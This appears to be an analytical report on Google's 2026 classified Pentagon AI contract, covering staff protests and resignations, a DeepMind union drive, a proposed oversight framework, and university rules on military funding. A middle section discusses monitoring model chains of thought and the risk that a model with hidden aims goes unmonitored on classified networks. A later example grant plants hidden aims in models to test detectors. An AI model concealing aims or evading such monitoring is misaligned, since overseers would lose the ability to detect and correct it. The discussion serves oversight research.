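The contracts also differ in what an employee can object to. Anyone can picture a drone camera and a target, but "any lawful government purpose" covers payroll as well as targeting. Google's behavior suggests that this difference matters. In February 2026 it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Bloomberg found that it did so after an internal ethics review, although Google officially blamed a lack of resources. So Google could still turn down a project that was openly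 about weapons. Under a general contract, reviewers never get to make that decision, because the military decides on each use later and doesn't have to tell Google.

### Alex Turner's bet

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, expected a mass protest to fail and tried to win over a few powerful people instead. After quitting, he described the attempt in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (July 2026), which is the only source for most of the private conversations reported below. He summarizes the conversations briefly, quotes nobody without permission and tells readers to discount what they can't verify. Other evidence confirms the public steps, such as the petition and Dean's signature on a court brief.

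In January, Department of Homeland Security officers killed two people, and Turner learned that Google sells cloud services to parts of the department. He first campaigned for Google to stop those sales, then widened the campaign when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies for unrestricted terms.

Turner reasoned that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. He thought a few very hard-to-replace people drive each AI team, so ten of them might be enough, or even one. He settled on Dean, who was Google's 30th employee and helped lead the Gemini project. Dean had publicly criticized the immigration raids and signed the 2018 pledge. Turner thought that if Dean told Pichai he would leave over the contract, Pichai would have to listen.

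Turner preferred one star to a group because a group can fall apart. If ten senior people agreed to quit together, Pichai could offer a few of them a $15 million bonus to stay, and once some accepted, the others would start to doubt that leaving would achieve anything. One person has no partners who might back out, but the weakness is that everything then depends on that person's decision.

Dean answered Turner's first message in February and suggested he write to Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google's cloud business. Turner did, and says none of them replied. Later that month he and some friends gathered about 250 signatures, mostly within DeepMind, on a petition asking Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines. The New York Times reported on the petition. Many of the signers wanted everyone protected from surveillance, but they asked for protection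 only for Americans because they thought the smaller request was more likely to succeed. Turner now regrets limiting the request.

Through March, he writes, senior managers kept assuring him that the leadership shared his concerns and would never accept an "all lawful uses" deal. He didn't believe them, and wrote a memo predicting that Google would give in. He was right, but he convinced nobody who could have acted on the memo.

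On March 17 Turner had lunch with Dean and proposed that he head a new body to review defense contracts. Turner says Dean didn't take up the idea. On April 1 Turner sent Hassabis a 25-page draft of contract terms and oversight rules. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their own staff, who seemed to like the draft but said an answer would take months. Google signed the classified contract that month. Turner found out from a group chat and left the company on June 9.

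### Did Dean threaten to quit?

Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat. If he had, Turner argues, the contract would contain at least one binding limit.

That doesn't follow, because the contract shows only that Dean didn't stop the deal, not whether he tried. The Pentagon had ordered its officials to put the clause in every AI contract, and it had just punished the one lab that refused. Turner himself concedes that it would have rejected his terms. Pichai could therefore only sign roughly what he was given or walk away, and if he had signed despite a threat from Dean, the text would have been much the same.

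Dean left Google in August after 27 years. He is starting a company with his longtime colleague Sanjay Ghemawat and others, and Google is investing in it. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reports that Pichai said they were leaving on good terms. Dean said the group wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. On the same day, Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Google said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

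No public evidence ties Dean's departure to the Pentagon contract. Turner acknowledges this in an August edit to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, but still writes that Dean honored his pledge by leaving. That is generous, because a person who leaves for other reasons and with the company's financial backing puts no pressure on it over weapons.

The departure does support one part of Turner's theory, because Dean was hard to replace. Pichai tried over several meetings to keep him and his colleagues, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 4% on the day of the two announcements. It is still unknown whether Pichai would have given up a Pentagon contract to keep Dean.

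### The statement that never came

Turner also looked for help outside Google. On February 25, two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, he was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a nonprofit founded in 2024. Its steering committee is chaired by Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade. Turner had worked in Russell's lab.

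Turner says he first asked Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, for a public statement, and that Bengio's office declined without giving a reason. He then interrupted Russell at lunch, and Russell agreed to try to bring in Bengio and Hinton, and to hold a vote of IASEAI's members on a statement.

Turner recorded the closing session, where Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" and said the law should protect a company's right to decline a sale. When Turner asked what he would say to Google and OpenAI, Russell replied that it "seems like that's up to them" whether they take the same stand. He said IASEAI would probably poll its members, and would try to do so online "if we have time". Mark Nitzberg, the interim director, said more firmly that IASEAI would ask its members' opinions. He directed non-members to the membership desk, and Turner paid the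 $75 fee.

The poll never took place. Turner says Nitzberg gave him a changing list of reasons, including that Anthropic had by then announced its refusal, and later stopped answering. (Nitzberg did refund the $75.)

Turner writes that Russell "promised" a poll, a little stronger than the words he quotes. Russell hedged, and two days is very little time for a new organization to consult its members on a fight with the US government. But Anthropic's case went on for months and Google didn't sign until late April, so the deadline doesn't explain the silence after February. Turner also asked for, but didn't get, a private introduction to Google's decision-makers, which would have been a much smaller step for Russell than a public statement.

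Russell, Nitzberg, Dean and Hassabis do not appear to have replied publicly to the essay. They may have reasons that Turner doesn't know, and some LessWrong readers suggested a few. One thought Turner's expectations of powerful people had been close to naive. Another argued that the government would never have left its access to the best models to chance, so the people he approached didn't have the power he imagined.

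### Who would read the model's reasoning?

Most of the essay is about broken promises, but an appendix argues that the contract also makes a catastrophe more likely.

Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text often contains signs of deception, though it isn't a perfectly accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Turner thinks any credible argument that an advanced Gemini model is safe would rely heavily on people or software checking the chain of thought. For that to work, someone with the right training must be able to see it.

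Google can't monitor its models on a classified network, because such networks have no connection to commercial data centers and the military won't send its plans to Google for review. Turner doesn't want Google's engineers reading military secrets, but he worries that nobody on the military side will have the training to do the monitoring instead. A model with a hidden aim would then have weak oversight where it could do the most damage, with access to powerful officials and important systems.

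Part of this is guesswork. Turner infers from the rules for classified systems that Google delivers servers to a military site, and he doesn't claim to have seen the arrangement. The Pentagon may be training monitors without announcing it. But the general problem is real, and Anthropic had a similar one, since its staff couldn't read what users typed to Claude on the same kind of network.

A supporter of defense money could use this appendix to argue the opposite of what Turner argued. If nobody at the Pentagon can monitor a model's reasoning, it most needs alignment researchers with security clearances, and somebody has to pay them. OpenAI says it has cleared safety researchers working on its own deployment. Turner hopes the military will build up the necessary expertise with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but he objects to handing over the model before that work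 is done.

### Who else left, and over what

René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google, resigned in June. Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026) quotes his farewell note, in which he objected to the Pentagon deal and accused Google of quietly abandoning its goal of carbon neutrality.

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, said in April that he felt "incredibly ashamed" of working there, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. He stayed until October, then told the BBC that Google's governance was too weak for military and classified use of AI and for developing superintelligence safely. It seemed to him that Google could not veto what the Pentagon does with its models and knew little about it.

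Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned later that month. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus, its contract to supply Israel's government and military with cloud and AI services. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using up her sick leave and vacation. *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) relays the BBC's finding that other DeepMind staff had also resigned or were leaving.

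The boycott of Reagan's missile defense program had some leverage because Congress could have satisfied the boycotters. Google could have satisfied only some of the people who resigned. Turner's written terms allowed missile defense and a good deal of intelligence work, but he thinks he would have stayed only a few more months even if Google hadn't signed. Kirsch objected to the lack of oversight, which Google could in principle improve. Liguori wrote to her colleagues that she no longer believed their technology would do more good than harm, so better contract language probably wouldn't have kept her.

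Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote the essay. One reader urged him to find a safety organization that would publicly support his next project, so that colleagues with smaller savings would dare to leave too. If philanthropists want researchers to be able to refuse military work, paying the ones who resign would be a fairly cheap way to help.

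### The union

DeepMind employees in London have tried to gain influence without leaving. In May they asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. The Communication Workers Union said the workers wanted to stop Israel and the US military from using Google's AI, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).

After talks with the company went badly, the unions applied on November 12 to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes, for a ballot covering about 1,000 staff. A union official complained that management had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides, as Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports.

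Turner worried that Pichai could buy off some members of a group, such as three of ten star researchers. A union avoids this problem because he can't easily buy off a thousand people who bargain through one representative. Its members can also threaten to strike and still keep their jobs.

The organizers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as technology that would let a military automate killing. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company considers this outside a union's business, which it limits to matters like hours and holiday pay. British law partly supports the company. A union that wins recognition through the committee gains a legal right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. It can bargain over other subjects only if the employer agrees, so the staff could win the vote and still have no say over Pentagon work.

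### What AI professionals told CSET

Petitions and resignations provide little evidence of what the rest of the industry thinks. In 2020 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published a survey of 160 AI professionals in American industry about working on projects funded by Pentagon grants or contracts.

About 38% of respondents felt positive about such work, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. Those who liked the idea mentioned interesting research and the chance to do good, and some hoped to influence the Pentagon. Those who disliked it worried mostly about how the Pentagon would use the technology. Respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones, and more willing if the money funded only basic research. About 40% said that stronger commitments to safety and privacy, or a defensive purpose, would make them more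 willing.

With 160 people, each of these percentages could be off by seven or eight points even if the sample was random. The survey is also dated, because CSET ran it before ChatGPT existed and before any lab had put a language model on a classified network. Opinions may have changed a lot since then, in either direction.

CSET's survey showed that the Maven protesters didn't speak for the whole industry. CSET asked about grants and contracts together, so the results can't show whether AI professionals see them differently. People who had worked for employers with Pentagon contracts tended to be more positive than the rest. They may have taken those jobs because they already approved, or they may have come to approve once they were there, as Kuipers would expect.

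### Whose trust was at stake

Opponents of defense money warn that it will make people trust safety researchers less. Google's case doesn't test this directly, because Google sold a product, and nobody has measured whether the public now discounts warnings from its researchers. But the case offers some evidence about three audiences other than the public.

Customers reacted more strongly to OpenAI's deal than to Google's. After OpenAI signed in February, users boycotted ChatGPT, and Sam Altman apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google signed weaker terms two months later and attracted much less attention. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune suspected that Google was counting on people having moved on. If so, the first company to sign took most of the reputational damage and made signing less risky for the next.

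In March 2026 The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the Maven contract eight years earlier under pressure from its staff. Their doubts grew when Google employees signed the court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner had recruited eight of the 18 signers from DeepMind, as well as Dean, so he may have helped slow the deal down. But a company that needs to prove it won't back out again also has a reason to accept the buyer's terms without argument and to keep its employees quiet.

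Turner argues that when people sign a pledge against autonomous weapons and then stay silent while their company sells AI without enforceable limits, everyone learns that their next pledge is worth less. A signer could answer that supplying a general model isn't the same as supporting a weapon, and that the contract says Google doesn't intend that use. That answer is arguable, but the signers still at Google don't appear to have given it. For AI safety, the people whose trust matters most are those who rely on a lab's promises, because much of the field's hope for the next few years rests on companies promising to stop if their models become too dangerous. Keeping such a promise would cost them far more than one contract.

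### Did losing staff change any decision?

Maven is the best example of resignations changing a company's course, but it is a weak one. About a dozen resignations came on top of thousands of signatures and weeks of bad press, so they may not have been why Google changed course. OpenAI had already tightened its surveillance language when Caitlin Kalinowski resigned. Google does not appear to have changed its Pentagon contract after any of the 2026 departures.

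Google's managers also had bigger staffing problems. Several top researchers, including a co-leader of Gemini, left for rival labs, and Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late by August. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes a unit whose troubles had little to do with the military. A handful of people leaving over ethics would add little to those losses.

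Resigning also has a downside for the cause. Each time someone leaves over a contract, the lab has one fewer person to oppose the next one, and whoever fills the job will have accepted it knowing about the Pentagon deal. Labs could lose many of their most cautious people this way without changing a single decision.

One resignation seems to have had an effect on employment contracts, though not on weapons. Liguori published her employment agreement, which barred her from criticizing DeepMind for the rest of her life. She could find no other frontier lab with such a strict term. According to Steinhorn, the company is now looking to amend these clauses, including in existing contracts. If it does, researchers who leave will be able to publicly criticize the Pentagon deal, though not to reveal anything classified.

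## Proposals to take the money on conditions

Google signed the Pentagon's terms, and Alex Turner's alternative draft never entered the negotiations. His draft takes a middle position, accepting defense money on conditions rather than refusing it or accepting it as offered. Universities have set conditions on research money for decades, and in 2024 a group of researchers proposed that they set more. A condition protects people only if the recipient can detect when the other side breaks it and then act on the breach, and both are difficult on a classified network.

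### What Turner's terms forbid

Turner published his draft as *A red line and oversight framework for government AI contracts* (2026), with "The Company" in place of Google so that any AI supplier could use it. The draft sets two main limits, which he calls Standards.

Standard 1, on the use of force, bars the company's AI from being part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises "appropriate human control" over each attack. That person must be identifiable and legally accountable, and must form an independent judgment about the target and the risk to civilians. A system fails the standard if it recommends targets too quickly for anyone to evaluate them, even if an officer approves each one. Reviewers would consider how many recommendations each officer handles and how long each decision takes.

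This is stricter than Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons, which allowed AI to help choose targets as long as a person approved them. Maven helped strike about 1,000 targets in one day in Iran. If 20 officers had divided the review of those targets, each working an eight-hour shift, they would have had almost ten minutes per target. With five officers, it would have been less than two and a half. Turner deliberately sets no minimum review time, so reviewers would have to decide whether either was enough.

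He defines force to include non-lethal weapons, police use of force and the destruction of property, but not hacking that affects only data and networks. He would allow automated defenses to shoot down missiles already in flight, but not to attack the launchers. This would cover defense against the hypersonic missile attack that Emil Michael asked Amodei about.

Standard 1 covers any AI that "materially contributes" to selecting targets, but exempts intelligence analysis that "supports but does not replace human targeting decisions". A ranked list of suspicious buildings could fit either description. Turner wants reviewers to treat doubtful cases as covered, but a sales team could still cite the exemption to argue that its product isn't.

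Standard 2 bars the AI from using bulk data to produce profiles, risk scores or predictions about an individual unless facts about that particular person already justify the scrutiny. The AI's own output can't supply those facts. Turner's limit covers data the government buys and data it collects incidentally, which closes two loopholes that critics found in OpenAI's contract. A judge must also approve the analysis if the person is an American anywhere or anyone on American soil.

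People in war zones get much less protection. The military may use AI there to pick out people it didn't previously know about, as long as any attack on them meets Standard 1.

### Who checks, and what happens after a breach

A review body of seven senior people would check contracts against both Standards. At least four members would come from AI research and two from teams that work with government customers. One would be an outside expert, such as a lawyer who specializes in the laws of war. Two or three members would hold top-secret clearances. The body would normally have ten business days to review a risky contract before the company signed it.

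If the reviewers found that a contract broke a Standard, they couldn't block it. The chief scientist or chief executive could overrule them but would have to explain why in writing. A yearly report to the company's AI employees would give the number of these overrides, and employees could refuse to work on the projects concerned. The main penalty for the company's leaders would be embarrassment in front of their own staff. Google's leaders signed the Pentagon deal despite a staff petition, so embarrassment may not be enough.

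The review body could veto only the removal of the monitoring that lets the company notice a breach. The company would have to be technically able to suspend an agency's service within 72 hours if it had good reason to think the agency had broken a Standard. The chief scientist and chief executive would decide whether to suspend it, and they could restrict some features instead if a full shutdown would endanger people. If an agency obstructed the monitoring, the company would suspend service within 15 days.

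For this to work, the company has to be able to monitor the model and shut it down. Turner's framework therefore requires any use that might involve force or profiling to run on the company's cloud, or on the customer's hardware with a permanent connection to the company. For networks without such a connection, the company would supply only narrow models for jobs like translation, with other abilities removed and a license that expires after 12 months. Anthropic could not have supplied Claude for Maven on these terms, because it had no way to monitor the model or shut it down.

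Turner accepts that a customer might restore the abilities the company removed. He asks only that doing so be more trouble than getting a general model elsewhere. Several other companies already supply the Pentagon with general models, so this condition is currently easy to meet but wouldn't prevent much.

### Would the Pentagon have signed it?

The Pentagon would almost certainly not accept Turner's conditions. He would add oversight by making the Pentagon show the company its legal analysis for each sensitive use, and the company would decline the uses that failed his Standards. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, explains that the strategy treats testing and other oversight as obstacles, which a new Barrier Removal Board can waive.

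His terms are even less likely to be accepted now than when he drafted them, because a 72-hour suspension would conflict with the White House's June memorandum on suppliers' control over military AI. A company that insisted on one might also risk the same treatment as Anthropic.

Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have refused, but argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google could then have walked away. He adds that if Google had shown some independence earlier, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic, though he concedes that xAI would still have supplied its models.

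This answer turns the framework into a reason to refuse the money rather than a way to take it safely. It could still be useful, because a company that publishes the terms it would accept is harder to portray as hostile to the military. But Anthropic managed that with just two red lines.

The Pentagon might accept some of the proposed conditions, such as cloud hosting and cleared company staff, which OpenAI says its contract already includes. Google could create a review body now without the Pentagon's permission, but its members would have little to review beyond the contract's wording, because Google can't see what the military does with its models.

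Turner also appeals to the company's self-interest. In 2026 an appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against the contractor CACI over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. A record of careful review could help an AI company defend itself in a similar case, though no court has yet held an AI supplier liable in this way.

### Carnegie Mellon's publication rule

Universities usually ask the simpler question of whether they can publish the results of research done with military money. Carnegie Mellon University's *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988) bars academic departments from "restricted" research, meaning all classified research and anything else that a sponsor can keep unpublished for more than six months. A sponsor may take up to six months to secure patents and 30 days to remove its own confidential information from a paper. For work that students need for their degrees, the policy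 allows only the 30-day review.

Other universities set different limits. Syracuse University's *Classified or Proprietary Research* sets the limit at 36 months, long enough to delay much of a PhD.

Carnegie Mellon's main exception is for its "semi-autonomous units", which belong to no academic department and may do restricted research. The policy names two, the Mellon Institute and the Software Engineering Institute. Professors can join this work as consultants or on leave, but the university ignores unpublished results when it decides on promotions. Widder and colleagues write that academic departments can get exceptions too. The policy itself bars restricted research in those departments outright, but lets the university weigh individual projects when it isn't clear how the rules apply.

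Most of the university's Pentagon funding is for the main exception to the rule, the Software Engineering Institute. In February 2024, PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news outlet, found that the institute accounted for more than $1 billion of the university's active Pentagon contracts and grants, which were worth about $1.2 billion in total. The university wrote in 1988 that it expected classified projects to remain a small fraction of the research in any unit, but PublicSource's *Whose drone is this?* (2018) reported that much of the institute's work was classified.

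The rule protects students and open debate, and it is easy to apply because it depends on dates and signatures, but it doesn't cover what the research is for. Students who met the vice provost for research in 2018 understood from the meeting that the university checked where classified work took place, not whether it was moral. That year, Carnegie Mellon University (2018) announced an agreement with the Army for "fundamental research" on processing intelligence automatically for operational use. Researchers could publish every result of such a project and still help the Army choose whom to watch.

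### The combat vehicle that wasn't a weapon

Carnegie Mellon distinguishes weapons research from other research, but not very strictly. In 2006 it unveiled Crusher, a 6.5-ton vehicle that could drive itself across rough country, carry more than 8,000 pounds of cargo and armor, and raise a mast for surveillance. The Army and DARPA had spent $35 million on the project. The university's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center Unveils Futuristic Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicles* (Carnegie Mellon Today), includes a prediction by the center's director that such vehicles would start in convoys and support work and then move to "tactical roles".

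Carnegie Mellon's decision to count an unarmed Crusher as non-weapons research, which Widder and colleagues criticize, has some merit. The technology could also be useful in farming and mining, and an army truck isn't a weapon. But the university's own headline called Crusher a combat vehicle, and under this definition the university could build all of an armed vehicle except the gun. A spokesperson told PublicSource in 2024 that Carnegie Mellon does no weapons research, but that assurance is weaker than it sounds if the university still uses the same definition.

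Crusher also shows a gap in publication rules. The Army and DARPA paid for a prototype that they would test in the field every three months. That is close to a product contract, yet a publication rule would allow it as long as the engineers could also write papers.

A rule about purpose wouldn't necessarily have stopped it either. The University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* bars programs whose "sole or primary purpose" is to destroy human life or maliciously incapacitate people, which would allow a self-driving vehicle that might later carry a gun.

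### Treating the Pentagon like a company

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) propose that universities oversee military funding the way many already oversee industry funding. Researchers would get ethics training, and administrators would examine the source of the money, to prevent biased results and protect the university's reputation. Universities would also set clear rules on which military projects they accept.

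They don't want universities to give up military money. They see little threat to academic freedom in defense research that is far from combat or helps the military only in a general way. They worry that, with autonomous weapons, university research will be used in deadlier weapons much sooner than before.

It is unclear whether any university has adopted the proposal. Carnegie Mellon's policy is decades older and covers both companies and the military, but its main purpose is to protect publication. Subrata Ghoshroy of MIT told PublicSource in 2018 that many German universities had begun to scrutinize defense research, while American universities left the decision to individual professors.

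A university committee could be especially useful against the slippery slope Kuipers described. A professor who changes one example at each renewal may not notice where the project is heading, but a committee that reads ten years of proposals side by side probably would.

The comparison with industry is imperfect because checks on industry money are meant to catch sponsors who want a particular result, such as a drug company that hopes its drug works. The Pentagon usually wants accurate results, and critics worry about how it will use them. The committee would also belong to the university, and a university that depends on the Pentagon as heavily as Carnegie Mellon does has its own reasons to approve a grant.

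Illah Nourbakhsh, a Carnegie Mellon roboticist who refuses military money, opposes university rules about it. He points out that other research can do harm too, and he would rather teach students to judge projects for themselves. Students who learn to do this can still benefit from a committee, because a student who objects to a project has little power over the professor who runs it.

### One grant under all three proposals

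Suppose DARPA offers a professor $1 million for a year to develop a test of whether a language model has hidden aims. The professor's team would plant aims in some models, try to detect them with the test, and measure how often it fails.

Turner's framework would allow this. He wrote it for companies that sell AI, and Standard 1 exempts research that doesn't involve real targets. If the Pentagon later used the test to approve a targeting model, Standard 1 would apply to that model but probably not to the test.

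Under Carnegie Mellon University's rule, the professor could do the work in an ordinary department if the team used public models and could publish promptly. If DARPA instead offered a classified model that the military was already using, the project would have to move to a semi-autonomous unit, and students couldn't use it for their degrees while the work stayed secret. The rule keeps the research open by excluding the models that most need testing, and supporters of defense money value access to those models.

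The kind of committee Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose would probably approve the public version because it is far from combat. It could also require the professor to return to the committee before accepting any classified follow-up.

### Which terms should change the answer

The right to publish matters most. In an invented example where nobody else would do the work, a safety test brings 10 units of safety benefit if everyone can use it, but 4 if only the Pentagon can. Either way, it does 5 units of harm, for example by making the military confident enough to use AI in more weapons, and has 2 units of other downsides. The work therefore does 3 units of net good if everyone can use the test, and 3 units of net harm if only the Pentagon can.

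| Version of the grant | Benefit | Harm | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 10 | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Secret | 4 | 5 | 2 | −3 |

With these numbers, a careful researcher should accept the published version and refuse the secret one. A 30-day review to remove DARPA's confidential data is harmless, but DARPA should not have the right to approve the paper, because it might want to hide the most important result, that a model already in use had failed the test.

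Ownership matters mainly because it lets the team release its code and data. AICRAFT's participants never got a public answer on that point. Ownership doesn't let a university control how the military uses the work. Under American law, a university can usually keep the patent on an invention made with a federal grant, but the government gets a free license to use it.

The professor would have no way to check how much harm a limit on later use prevented, though such a limit sounds like the most valuable term. The professor might ask DARPA to promise that nobody will use the test to approve weapons, or to find and remove a model's refusals. For the secret version to break even, that promise would have to prevent 3 of the 5 units of harm. If the project is acceptable only with the promise, the professor should refuse it.

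Exit terms can change whether researchers should take the money for a long project. In Kuipers's story, researchers go along with each change to the project because their students depend on the funding. A grant that paid students for another year after the professor stopped would make it much easier to leave. It would also protect them if the funder cancelled the grant, as the Pentagon did to social scientists in its Minerva program in 2025.

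### What the recipient can check and enforce

| Condition | Could the recipient detect a breach on a classified network? | Could it enforce the term? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over each attack | Only with monitoring or cleared staff inside, and logs show an officer's speed better than their judgment | By suspending the model, if the company's leaders dare and the contract lets them |
| No profiling from bulk data | Only with monitoring or cleared staff inside | In the same way |
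| Narrow models on unconnected networks | No | By refusing a new license, though a customer with a copy could keep running the model |
| Right to publish | Yes, because the sponsor has to ask the researcher to hold something back | By publishing, unless the government classifies the work |
| University review of military grants | No, since the committee sees only proposals and renewals | By rejecting the next grant |
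| Right to release code and data | Yes, for the same reason as with publication | By releasing them early |
| Limits on later use of a published test | No | Hardly, since anyone can use a published method |
| Right to stop, with students paid | Yes, because the payments would stop | Through the university's lawyers |

The terms a researcher can rely on mostly cover the researcher's own actions, such as publishing, releasing code or leaving. Terms about the military's actions can be checked only by someone with access to its network. This favors research grants over product contracts, because a grant can be worth taking even if its only reliable terms cover the researcher's actions, while a company that sells a model mostly needs terms about what the military does with it.

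Cleared staff would help a company, but a breach they saw could still stay secret. Under Turner's proposal, cleared reviewers would give their colleagues an unclassified summary of their findings. He argues that the summary belongs to the company and that the government has no authority to classify it. But the government might disagree, and he would not require reviewers to speak if a lawyer confirmed that they faced a real legal risk.

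Enforcement also depends on the type of contract. Lawfare notes that the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, in which the only safeguards and dispute procedures are those the two sides negotiate, within the limits of federal law. Outsiders who haven't seen those terms can't tell whether a red line is enforceable.

Congress could have someone other than the supplier do the checking. The Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* calls for independent technical bodies with security clearances and the legal authority to verify that safeguards work in classified systems. Their inspectors could examine systems that a professor or a software company can't, and would have no contract to lose by reporting a breach. Turner would welcome binding rules from Congress, and wrote his framework so that a company could retire each Standard once a law was at least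 as strict.
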